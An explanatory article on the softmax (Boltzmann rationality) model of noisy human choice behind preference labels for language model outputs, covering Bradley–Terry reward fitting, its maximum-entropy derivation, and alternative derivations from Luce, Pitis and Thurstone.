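# The maximum-entropy model of noisy human choice, and how consistency tests check it on preference labels for language model outputs

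## Preference labels and the softmax rule for noisy choice

A preference label records how a person, called an annotator, judged one or more of a language model's responses to a prompt. Developers collect these labels because much of what they want from a model, such as a clear explanation or a decent poem, can't be checked against an answer key. Judging is also easier than writing. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback that people can pick the better of two answers well before they could write it themselves.

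The most common label is a choice between two responses. Each record in a dataset of such choices contains a prompt, the response the annotator preferred and the one they rejected. Annotators can also rank several responses from best to worst, or rate a single response on a scale such as 1 to 5. Some interfaces collect a graded comparison on a Likert scale, running from "A much better" to "B much better". Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forced annotators to pick a side, while public voting sites tend to allow ties. According to Lambert, most developers then discard the grade and keep only which response was preferred.

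### What the labels are for

The first use of these labels is in training. Developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with one extra output layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They then train the main model to produce responses that get high numbers. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made it standard. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, and an annotator ranked four to nine responses for each prompt in the reward model's training data. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward model but still need the labels. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows that direct preference optimisation keeps the same assumption as RLHF about how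 annotators choose.

Leaderboards also use preference labels. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors compare the answers of two models and vote for one or declare a tie, and the site ranks models from the votes. Arena's annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling comparison tests to companies.

Human labels are also used to check model judges, which are language models that give preference labels in place of people. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes such a check on a dataset in which five people labelled each conversation turn. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items. On those items, the model judge scored 0.93 against the human verdict when the labels had two values and 0.63 when they were Likert ratings. Its scores were lower where the people agreed less.

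### Why a method needs a model of mistakes

Preference labels often conflict. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of four texts and agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with their hired annotators less often, 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

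Expertise does not seem to eliminate disagreement between labelers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the three did not all agree on 42% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

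Preference labels conflict for several reasons. Annotators work under time pressure and from instructions open to interpretation, and two reasonable people may want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an annotator may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident response that is wrong.

How often people disagree also depends on what they are comparing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest, where one was a human-written reference summary. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%. This suggests that much of the disagreement was error rather than taste, though people also tend to conform when they discuss a question.

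Suppose that three annotators prefer response A and two prefer response B. A may be slightly better and the pair hard to judge, or A may be much better and two annotators made mistakes. A majority vote picks A in both cases and doesn't measure the size of the gap. A reward is a number assumed to represent how good the annotator thinks a response is. Inferring rewards from labels requires an assumption about how likely a mistake is at each size of gap. Cleaning the data first does little to replace that assumption. The summarisation researchers found that filtering their labels generally made the reward model less accurate, and that dropping annotators with poor agreement rates did not help.

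Even an agreement rate is hard to interpret without such a statement, because a model may be able to match an expert more often than two experts match each other. Suppose that on every pair each expert independently picks the likelier response 83% of the time. Two experts then agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), close to the 71.4% that the study of research reports treats as a practical ceiling for any model trained on its labels. But a judge who always picks the likelier response matches any one expert 83% of the time, so the ceiling in this example is higher than the agreement rate. Similarly, a model judge that chooses more consistently than people do may explain a result in *TaP* (2025), a study of automated labelling. On 300 pairs, people agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, while agreement between a person and a model judge went as high as 90.33%.

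### The softmax rule

Most methods make the same assumption about mistakes. Let *x* be the prompt and *C* the choice set, meaning the responses among which the annotator chooses. The probability that the annotator chooses response *y* is

$$P(y \mid x, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(x,y))}{\sum_{y' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(x,y'))}$$

where *r(x, y)* is the reward of response *y*, *exp* is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over every response *y′* in the choice set, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient *β* sets how strongly choices follow reward: at 0 the annotator chooses at random, and at very large values almost never errs. (Papers on training language models often use the same letter for something unrelated, the weight of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point.)

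This is the softmax rule, which economists call the logit model. In AI alignment it is usually called Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the field's most common model of noisy choice. It is also used outside text. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies it to comparisons, demonstrations, and even a person switching a robot off, which the paper treats as a choice between stopping the robot and leaving it alone.

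If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and *β* is 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The annotator therefore chooses the best response 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. Adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

When only two responses A and B are on offer, dividing top and bottom by the exponential for A leaves

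$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r_A - r_B))} = \sigma(\beta\,(r_A - r_B))$$

Here *A ≻ B* means that the annotator prefers A to B, *r_A* and *r_B* are the two rewards, and *σ(z)* = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula above is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength and set the chance that one item beats another to its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of the item's reward gives this formula.

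At *β* = 1 the numbers run as follows.

| Reward gap | Odds for the better response | Chance that the annotator chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

When *β* = 1, each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72, so the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If the researchers who compared summaries all judged by one set of rewards, with independent errors, then 65% agreement corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 and 80% agreement to about 2.1.

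The softmax rule also covers rankings if each ranking is treated as a series of choices. The annotator uses the rule to pick the best response from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model. For three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the annotator has a 67% chance of choosing the top response first and then a 73% chance of ordering the other two correctly, so the chance of getting the whole order right is about 49%.

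### Fitting a reward model to labels

A reward model has adjustable parameters, written together as *θ*, and gives each response a reward *r_θ(x, y)*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of one label is *σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))*, where *y_w* is the response that won and *y_l* the one that lost. The coefficient *β* has dropped out because developers fix it at 1: doubling *β* and halving every reward would give identical probabilities. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset *D*, its likelihood, is the product of these terms. Training looks for the *θ* that makes the likelihood as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives a loss to minimise:

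$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in D} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Suppose the current reward model scores A two units above B. A label for A adds only 0.13 to the loss, while a label for B adds 2.13, so labels that contradict a confident score have a strong effect on it. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. If all 100 prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The best-fitting gap is therefore finite only because some annotators prefer B, which the method counts as a mistake whether or not it is one.

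Preference labels can't determine the absolute level of reward, because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The InstructGPT team therefore had to set the zero point by hand, giving human-written demonstrations an average score of 0. Raheja and Pochhi call the reward "scale-free" for this reason, but the term is too loose, because multiplying the rewards does change the probabilities once *β* is fixed. For example, doubling every reward raises a 73% probability of choosing one output over another to 88%.

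The assumption that labels are independent also fits real data poorly. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one person in one sitting. When the InstructGPT team shuffled these comparisons together with those from other rankings, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they switched to processing all the comparisons for a prompt together. Ziegler and colleagues fitted the softmax rule directly to choices among four texts, so they did not need to split the choices into pairs.

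### Why this form of noise

The labels don't require an exponential. Many other curves start at 50% and climb towards 100% as the gap grows, and one could fit a reward model with any of them. People use the softmax rule partly out of habit and convenience. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" and says that it worked in early RLHF and stuck.

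There is also a principled argument, which relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, an annotator who is equally likely to choose either of two responses has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. A split of 73% to 27% has an entropy of 0.58, and an annotator who always chooses the same response has an entropy of 0. Using a high-entropy distribution means assuming little about which response the annotator will choose. The softmax rule is the distribution with the highest entropy among those that achieve a given average reward, and Jeon and colleagues offer a derivation of this kind as a reason to use it.

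An argument of that kind shows what to assume when little else is known about the annotator, but annotators may not actually err in this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from their best choice systematically and not just at random, and Raheja and Pochhi point to cyclic preferences and to annotators who want different things. Once the rewards and *β* are fixed, the rule gives an exact probability for every choice. It therefore predicts how often three comparisons will form a cycle, how often an annotator will change their answer when asked again, and how adding a third response will affect the choice between the first two. These predictions can be checked against preference labels on language model outputs.

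## Deriving the softmax rule from maximum entropy

Under the principle of maximum entropy, a modeller chooses the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with the known facts. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle in 1957. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, presents it as a general rule of inference in which people use everything they know and assume nothing more. Someone who knows nothing therefore gives every outcome the same probability.

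Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, illustrates the principle with a stray atom in a crystal. The atom can sit at any of *n* positions, and experiments have shown that cos(*kx*), where *x* is the atom's position, averages 0.3. Many distributions over the positions have that average. The one with the highest entropy gives each position a probability proportional to exp(0.63 cos(*kx*)), which is the softmax rule with the cosine in place of reward and 0.63 in place of *β*. The exponential appears because the known fact is an average, so the same reasoning leads from an annotator's average reward to the softmax rule.

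### The derivation

Jeon and colleagues set this out in an appendix. They start from a perfectly rational person, who always picks the option with the highest reward, and then let the person fall short of that by an average amount *ε*. They take the idea from Herbert Simon, who argued that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. For *n* responses with rewards *r₁* to *r_n* and choice probabilities *p₁* to *p_n*, the constraint is

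$$\sum_i p_i r_i = r_{\max} - \varepsilon$$

where *r_max* is the reward of the best response. Jeon and colleagues then state the solution and cite Jaynes for it. The steps in between are short. The aim is to make the entropy as large as possible while keeping to this constraint and making the probabilities add up to 1. The usual method is to add each constraint to the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier:

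$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i + \lambda\Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big) + \beta\Big(\sum_i p_i r_i - r_{\max} + \varepsilon\Big)$$

At the maximum, a small change in any one probability makes no difference to this expression, so its derivative with respect to each *p_i* is zero:

$$-\log p_i - 1 + \lambda + \beta r_i = 0$$

Solving for *p_i* gives exp(*λ* − 1) × exp(*βr_i*). The first factor is the same for every response, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so

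$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_j \exp(\beta r_j)$$

This is the softmax rule, and the rationality coefficient *β* is the multiplier on the reward constraint. It measures how much the maximum entropy falls for each extra unit of average reward required. At *β* = 1, requiring the annotator to earn 0.01 more on average lowers the maximum entropy by about 0.01.

To confirm that this is a maximum, take any other distribution *q* with the same average reward. Under the softmax rule the logarithm of *p_i* is *βr_i* minus a constant, so its average depends only on the average reward and is the same under *p* and *q*. It follows that

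$$H(p) - H(q) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* is from *p* and is positive unless the two are identical. Therefore, no other distribution with that average reward has as much entropy.

### How the shortfall determines β

The value of *β* has to make the average reward come out at *r_max* − *ε*. Only one value does. When *β* rises slightly, each *p_i* changes at a rate of *p_i* times the difference between *r_i* and the average reward, so responses with above-average rewards gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying each change by its reward and adding up gives

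$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\beta} = \sum_i p_i\,(r_i - \mathbb{E}[r])^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

where *E[r]* is the average reward and *Var(r)* its variance. A variance is positive unless all the rewards are equal, so the average reward keeps rising with *β* and reaches each possible value once. (If all the rewards are equal, *ε* can only be 0 and every *β* gives the same even split.)

For responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the correspondence runs as follows.

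| β | Average reward | Shortfall ε | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ | 0 | 2 | always picks the worst |
| −1 | 0.425 | 1.575 | tends to pick the worst |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | picks at random |
| 1 | 1.575 | 0.425 | tends to pick the best |
| 2 | 1.851 | 0.149 | usually picks the best |
| towards ∞ | 2 | 0 | always picks the best |

The largest possible error is the highest reward minus the lowest, which is 2 here. Jeon and colleagues print the subtraction in the reverse order, which would give −2, and no positive *ε* could be smaller than that.

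A negative *β* describes someone who does worse than chance. Labels alone can't rule this out, because reversing the sign of *β* and of every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simpler models doesn't remove this ambiguity either. The modeller therefore has to assume that annotators do better than chance, and can build this in by requiring an average reward of *at least* *r_max* − *ε*. For any target above the random chooser's average, this gives the same solution as requiring exactly *r_max* − *ε*, and *β* never drops below 0.

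The match between *ε* and *β* also holds only for one choice set at a time. Suppose the annotator in the table has a shortfall of 0.425, and the middle response is removed. If the shortfall stays at 0.425, the annotator now picks the best response 79% of the time, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.65 instead of 1. The odds of best over worst fall from 7.4:1 to 3.7:1. If *β* stays at 1 instead, the odds don't change. A stable *ε* and a stable *β* are therefore different hypotheses about people. The derivation starts from a stable *ε*, but reward models are built on a stable *β*.

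### What entropy adds to the average

With three responses, fixing the average reward leaves one degree of freedom, and maximizing entropy determines it. Each row below has an average reward of 1.575. Entropy is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Worst (reward 0) | Middle (reward 1) | Best (reward 2) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2125 | 0 | 0.7875 | 0.52 |
| 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.738 | 0.75 |
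| 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.83 |
| 0.037 | 0.350 | 0.613 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.68 |

The third row is the softmax rule at *β* = 1. An annotator who behaved as in the first row would pick the worst response about a fifth of the time and never pick the middle one. People could conceivably behave like that, but the average is no evidence that they do, and a modeller who assumed it would be adding information they don't have.

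The result depends on using Shannon entropy to measure spread. Another common measure is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is smaller for more spread-out distributions. Minimising that sum at the same average reward gives probabilities of 0.046, 0.333 and 0.621, which rise in a straight line with reward. Hack (2023), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, argues that Shannon entropy is an imperfect stand-in for a more basic ordering of distributions by uncertainty, called majorization. In that ordering, a distribution becomes more uncertain when probability moves from a more likely outcome to a less likely one. Majorization can't rank some pairs of distributions, including the softmax and straight-line ones, because the softmax rule puts more probability on both the best response and the worst. Calling the softmax rule the least committal option therefore assumes that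 Shannon entropy is the right measure of uncertainty. One reason to prefer Shannon entropy is that the entropies of independent choices add up, which matters once an annotator makes more than one comparison.

### Why pairs need a shared constraint

Most preference labels compare two responses. With only two, the average loss alone determines the choice probabilities, and maximizing entropy adds nothing. Suppose A is better than B by a gap of Δ. The annotator loses nothing by choosing A and loses Δ by choosing B, so an average loss of *ε* means they choose B with probability *ε*/Δ. A modeller can still solve *σ(βΔ)* = 1 − *ε*/Δ for *β*, but every probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some *β*, so the logistic function rules none of them out.

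The same is true of many pairs if each has its own *ε*. For example, if two pairs have gaps of 1 and 2 and a shortfall of 0.2 each, the annotator chooses the better response 80% of the time on the first pair and 90% on the second. *β* is then ln 4, or 1.39, for the first pair and 1.10 for the second. A modeller could reproduce any curve relating gap size to the chance of a correct choice by picking a suitable *ε* for each gap.

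A shared *β* needs a single constraint that covers all the pairs. Suppose the modeller knows only the total reward that the annotator earns over *K* comparisons. Maximising the entropy of the whole set of choices then involves one multiplier for reward, and the solution for every pair *k* is

$$P(A_k \succ B_k) = \sigma(\beta\,\Delta_k)$$

with the same *β* throughout. This version also makes the choices independent of each other, because linking them would lower the entropy of the set without changing the total reward. It therefore supplies both assumptions behind the usual loss function for reward models, a common scale and independent labels.

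| Assumption | Better response chosen, gap 1 | Better response chosen, gap 2 | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ε of 0.2 for each pair | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Common β of ln 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Common β of about 1.20 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The last row is the maximum-entropy answer for someone who knows that the two shortfalls add up to 0.40. Its entropy is 0.830 nats, only slightly higher than the first row's 0.825. Under the maximum-entropy principle we choose the higher value however small the difference, but an annotator who behaved as in the first row would not be behaving very strangely.

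The common *β* is the part of the derivation that pairwise labels can contradict, but it is hard to check because nobody observes the gaps. If the two pairs had no response in common, a modeller could keep *β* at ln 4 and explain the 90% figure by saying that the second gap was really 1.58. Comparisons that share responses rule out this kind of explanation. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Under a common *β*, the two gaps are equal and the gap between A and C is their sum, so the annotator must prefer A to C 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time. If each pair can have its own *β*, the first two figures imply only that the annotator prefers A to C more than half the time.

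Whether one constraint should cover every choice is an empirical question about annotators. Someone may judge recipes carefully and tax advice carelessly. A modeller who knew that would have to use separate constraints, since the maximum-entropy principle requires using all available information. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single *β* with one that varies with the situation a person is in. One person's behaviour then doesn't show whether they care little about an outcome or are bad at achieving it. Lerner's method tells the two apart by assuming that several people share the same goal and differ only in skill. The paper gives little evidence that this works on people, because Lerner recovered the right values only from simulated agents in a toy environment and did not complete the planned experiments. Preference labels would have the same problem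 if *β* varied freely from prompt to prompt, and the sizes of reward gaps on different prompts could not be compared.

### Matching averages that can be observed

The satisficing derivation has a weakness at its first step. Jaynes restricts the principle to "testable" information, meaning that there is a definite procedure for deciding whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. In the crystal example, experimenters measured the average. Nobody can measure an annotator's average reward, because reward is what modellers are trying to infer from the labels. The derivation therefore shows what a modeller should believe given the rewards and the shortfall, neither of which they know in practice.

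An earlier use of maximum entropy avoids this. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to work out what taxi drivers care about from the routes they take. Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and required the model's average counts to equal the drivers' averages. Many distributions over routes satisfy that requirement. The one with the highest entropy is

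$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where *f* is the route's list of counts, *θ* is a list of multipliers with one for each count, and *θ · f* is the sum of each count times its multiplier. In the satisficing derivation, the modeller puts in the rewards and gets *β* out. Here the modeller puts in observed averages, and the multipliers that come out are the weights in the reward. There is no separate *β*, because the size of the weights already reflects how consistently the drivers chose.

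The same weights maximise the likelihood of the observed routes. The slope of the log-likelihood is the drivers' average counts minus the model's, so it is zero exactly when the two match. The same is true for preference labels if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood then gives the highest-entropy choice probabilities for which the average features of the predicted choices match those of the responses annotators chose. Suppose exactly one response in every pair cites a source, this is the only feature, and annotators choose the response with the source 73% of the time. The weight on citing a source is then ln(73/27), or about 1.

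This derivation seems a better foundation for reward modelling than the satisficing argument. It starts from facts a developer can check, and it explains why all the comparisons share one scale, because constraints averaged over the whole dataset give a single set of weights. But it depends on listing the right features. If annotators care about tone and tone isn't on the list, the model treats two responses that differ only in tone as equally good. Modern reward models learn their features during training, so no one could have listed the averages beforehand.

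The experiment used data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, which Ziebart and colleagues divided into about 13,000 trips. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver travelled, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time and 77.3% for a model that applied the softmax rule separately at each junction. The whole-route model also gave the drivers' routes a higher average log probability than the junction-by-junction model, −6.85 against −7.91. Both of these models use the exponential, so comparing them gives some evidence about where to apply it but very little about whether another curve would have predicted the drivers' routes better.

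The probabilities depend on where the softmax rule is applied, as a small example from the same paper shows. Three equally good routes lead from one place to another. One splits off at the first junction, and the other two share a road before separating. A softmax over whole routes gives each a probability of one third. A softmax at each junction gives the first route 50% and the other two 25% each, and these figures change for the return journey. An annotator who first decided between a short answer and a long one, then compared the long ones, would resemble the junction model. Maximum entropy doesn't determine which model is right, because a modeller has to specify the alternatives before measuring entropy over them. The same difficulty arises with near-duplicate responses, which could be counted as one alternative or several.

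### Is satisficing really an average?

Jeon and colleagues go too far when they conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are "in fact equivalent". By their own account, Simon's idea was that people pick an option above some satisfactory threshold. That threshold applies to each choice, while Jeon and colleagues constrain the average over many choices, and the two can lead to quite different behaviour.

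With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 again, an annotator who accepts anything worth at least 1 and chooses at random among the acceptable responses picks the middle and best ones half the time each and never picks the worst. Their average reward is 1.5. The softmax rule with that average gives the worst response a probability of 11.6%, the middle one 26.8% and the best one 61.6%. The difference is larger still if the annotator reads the responses in order and stops at the first acceptable one, even if the next is far better, because order doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. This is the more natural way to read Simon.

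Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise say that noisy rationality fails to capture satisficing, along with framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring (the pull of the first figure a person saw). Much of this disagreement is about what "satisficing" means. The equivalence holds by construction if it means reaching a certain average, but fails if it means stopping at a threshold.

A defender of the derivation could reply that thresholds vary. The same annotator may be strict in the morning and accept anything by late afternoon, and the modeller sees only the choices pooled together. Suppose that an annotator choosing among responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 accepts any response 27% of the time, insists on a reward of at least 1 in 31% of cases and insists on 2 in the other 42%, picking at random among whatever is acceptable. The resulting choice probabilities are 0.09, 0.245 and 0.665, so this mixture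 of satisficers matches a Boltzmann-rational annotator who follows the softmax rule at *β* = 1. But some mixture of thresholds can reproduce *any* set of probabilities that rises with reward, so the match gives no reason to favour the exponential.

The objection may still matter less in practice than in theory. If someone removes the worst response, the mixture just described predicts that the annotator will choose the best one 71% of the time, and the softmax rule predicts 73%. It would take nearly 2,000 labels for that difference to reach two standard errors. An annotator who stops at the first acceptable response would be much easier to detect, since swapping the order of the responses would change their choice.

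### Does the modeller's ignorance describe the annotator?

The deeper objection is that maximum entropy is a rule for choosing probabilities when the modeller knows little, while annotators make mistakes for reasons that don't depend on what the modeller knows. Jaynes considers a general form of this objection, that there is no reason to expect observed frequencies to match maximum-entropy probabilities. He gives three replies, which are not equally convincing when applied to annotators.

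He argues that the probabilities do correspond to frequencies in a precise sense. Counting gives one such sense. For example, an annotator whose 100 labels have a total reward of 158, on responses worth 0, 1 and 2, could have chosen the worst response 9 times, the middle one 24 times and the best one 67 times, which is close to the softmax rule. Or they could have chosen them 21, 0 and 79 times. The first split can occur in over five trillion times as many orders as the second. If every sequence of labels with that total is equally likely, frequencies close to the softmax rule's are overwhelmingly likely to appear. But this assumption is a claim about annotators, and it fails for someone who dislikes middling answers.

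He also replies that most realistic problems don't need the link to frequencies. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) develops this point by warning against what he calls the "Mind Projection Fallacy". He argues that probabilities express what someone can infer from their information and need not correspond to any physical tendency in the thing they describe. On this view, a modeller can give a response a 73% chance of being chosen even if the annotator's every choice follows fixed rules that the modeller doesn't know.

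This position is coherent, but it doesn't help someone training a reward model. If annotators' accuracy rises with the reward gap along some curve other than the logistic, the fitted gaps are wrong, however little the modeller assumed. The success of maximum entropy in physics doesn't help much either. Jaynes says that the principle makes reliable predictions only about quantities for which it gives a sharply peaked distribution. He credits its success in physics to the enormous number of microscopic states, whereas an annotator chooses among two responses, or perhaps nine.

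His remaining reply, the most useful one here, is that the principle is most valuable when its predictions fail. A modeller who finds a mismatch learns that the constraints omit some influence, and can add it. For example, suppose annotators choose the first response they see more often than the softmax rule predicts. If the modeller adds a constraint on how often the first response wins and maximises entropy again, the score of whichever response comes first gains a term *γ*. The chance of choosing A becomes *σ(βΔ + γ)* when A is shown first and *σ(βΔ − γ)* when it is shown second. If *β* = 1, the gap *Δ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.4, an annotator picks the better response 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second.

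Labels can refute the claim that average reward is the only constraint needed and that one *β* covers every comparison. To test that claim fairly, a researcher has to fix the list of constraints before looking at the labels, because a model with enough added constraints would fit any labels. For the same reason, no set of labels could refute maximum entropy itself.

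## Other derivations of the same rule

Psychologists and economists have derived the softmax rule in several other ways. Most of these derivations start from a claim about the person choosing, whereas maximum entropy starts from what the modeller knows. This makes them easier to test, because we can check that claim against labels.

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce published a derivation that needs only one condition, now known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The odds of choosing one response over another must not depend on what else is in the choice set. If an annotator picks A three times as often as B when those are the only two options, they must keep that ratio when choosing from a set of ten that includes both.

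To see what follows, give each response a strength *v* equal to the chance that the annotator picks it from the full set. Under IIA, the odds between two responses in any smaller set *S* equal the ratio of their strengths. The probabilities in that set must add up to 1, so

$$P_S(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

Labels determine the strengths only up to a common multiplier (Yellott, 1977, *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*).

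Writing *v* as exp(*βr*) turns this into the softmax rule, but that only changes the notation, since every positive number is the exponential of something. Suppose reward had its own scale, such as the dollars an annotator would pay for each response. An annotator who chose in proportion to the square of the dollars would satisfy Luce's axiom without following a softmax rule in dollars. *β* also has no separate meaning in Luce's derivation, because the substitution defines only the product *βr*.

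### Pitis's theorem

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, fills this gap by giving reward a scale first. He starts from the standard axioms of expected utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced for choices between gambles, and adds a requirement that preferences stay consistent over time. Together these make differences in reward meaningful. He applies the expected utility axioms only to chance events that the environment imposes, and uses separate axioms for how the agent chooses among its options. Two of those determine the choice probabilities:

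- The odds between two options depend only on the difference between their rewards.
- An option with a higher reward has a higher probability.

Let *ψ(d)* be the odds for a reward gap of *d*. Suppose A is better than B by *d₁*, and B is better than C by *d₂*. When all three are on offer, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, because B's probability cancels. Therefore

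$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$$

This is one of Cauchy's functional equations. If a gap of 1 gives odds of 3, a gap of 2 must give odds of 9 and a gap of one half must give √3. The same reasoning determines the odds for every rational gap, and because the odds rise with the gap, these values also determine the odds for irrational gaps. The solution is *ψ(d)* = exp(*βd*), where *β* is the increase in the log odds for each extra unit of reward. In this example, *β* is ln 3, or about 1.10.

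The argument needs at least three options. If A and C are the only options, there is no B to cancel, and *ψ* can be any increasing function for which reversing the gap inverts the odds. Pitis acknowledges that IIA therefore doesn't require *ψ* to be exponential in the pairwise comparisons typical of RLHF.

The theorem also covers how much an agent values having a choice. Pitis adds that improving an option can't make the choice less valuable, and that an option's probability depends only on how much value the choice set would lose without it. This gives

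$$V(C) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{i \in C} \exp(\beta r_i) = \sum_{i \in C} p_i r_i + \frac{1}{\beta} H(p)$$

For rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with *β* = 1, the value is 2.41, which is the average reward of 1.575 plus the entropy of 0.83. This exceeds the best option's reward of 2 because this agent values being able to choose. Removing the best option lowers the value by 1.094, and 1 − exp(−1.094) is 0.665, the probability of choosing that option. Pitis calls the condition linking value to probability a strong assumption, and he assumes without explanation that choosing has value. A modeller who only wants to predict labels can ignore this part of the theorem.

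Pitis offers his axioms as norms for designed agents and contrasts this with Luce's aim of describing people. An engineer might want IIA because it lets them add or remove actions without recalibrating the others. That is a good reason to build an agent that satisfies IIA, but it doesn't show that annotators' choices satisfy it.

### Noisy impressions

Another derivation puts the randomness in the annotator's perception. The psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested in 1927 that people form a noisy impression of each option, equal to its true value plus a random error, and pick the option with the best impression. Economists call this a random utility model. It produces the softmax rule if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution:

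$$P(X \le x) = \exp(-\exp(-\beta x))$$

Yellott credits this result to Holman and Marley. Their proof takes *β* = 1 and writes each error as −log *Y*, where *Y* is an exponentially distributed waiting time. The response with the largest *r* − log *Y* has the smallest *Y*/exp(*r*). The choice is therefore like a race between alarms, in which each response's alarm goes off at random at a rate of exp(*r*). The chance that a given alarm rings first is its share of the total rate, which is the softmax probability. In this derivation, a larger *β* means smaller errors, with a standard deviation of about 1.28/*β*.

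Errors affect a pairwise choice only through their difference, and the Bradley–Terry model requires that difference to follow a logistic distribution. Gumbel errors meet this requirement, and Yellott showed that some other error distributions do too. But when people choose from sets of three as well as pairs, only Gumbel errors satisfy Luce's axiom.

Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker condition. If someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk is instead offered ten identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the total chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. When each cup has an independent error, the choice depends on the highest of ten errors for each drink. The highest of ten Gumbel errors has the same distribution as one error, shifted up by ln 10, so every drink gains equally and the probabilities don't change. With normal errors they do change, because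 the highest of ten varies less than a single error. If two drinks differ in value by 1 and each error has a standard deviation of 1, offering ten cups of each raises the chance of choosing the better drink from 76% to about 89%.

This argument is less convincing for text. An annotator who misjudges a response would presumably misjudge an exact copy in the same way. If copies share an error, the probabilities stay the same under any error distribution, so the condition is no longer a reason to prefer the Gumbel.

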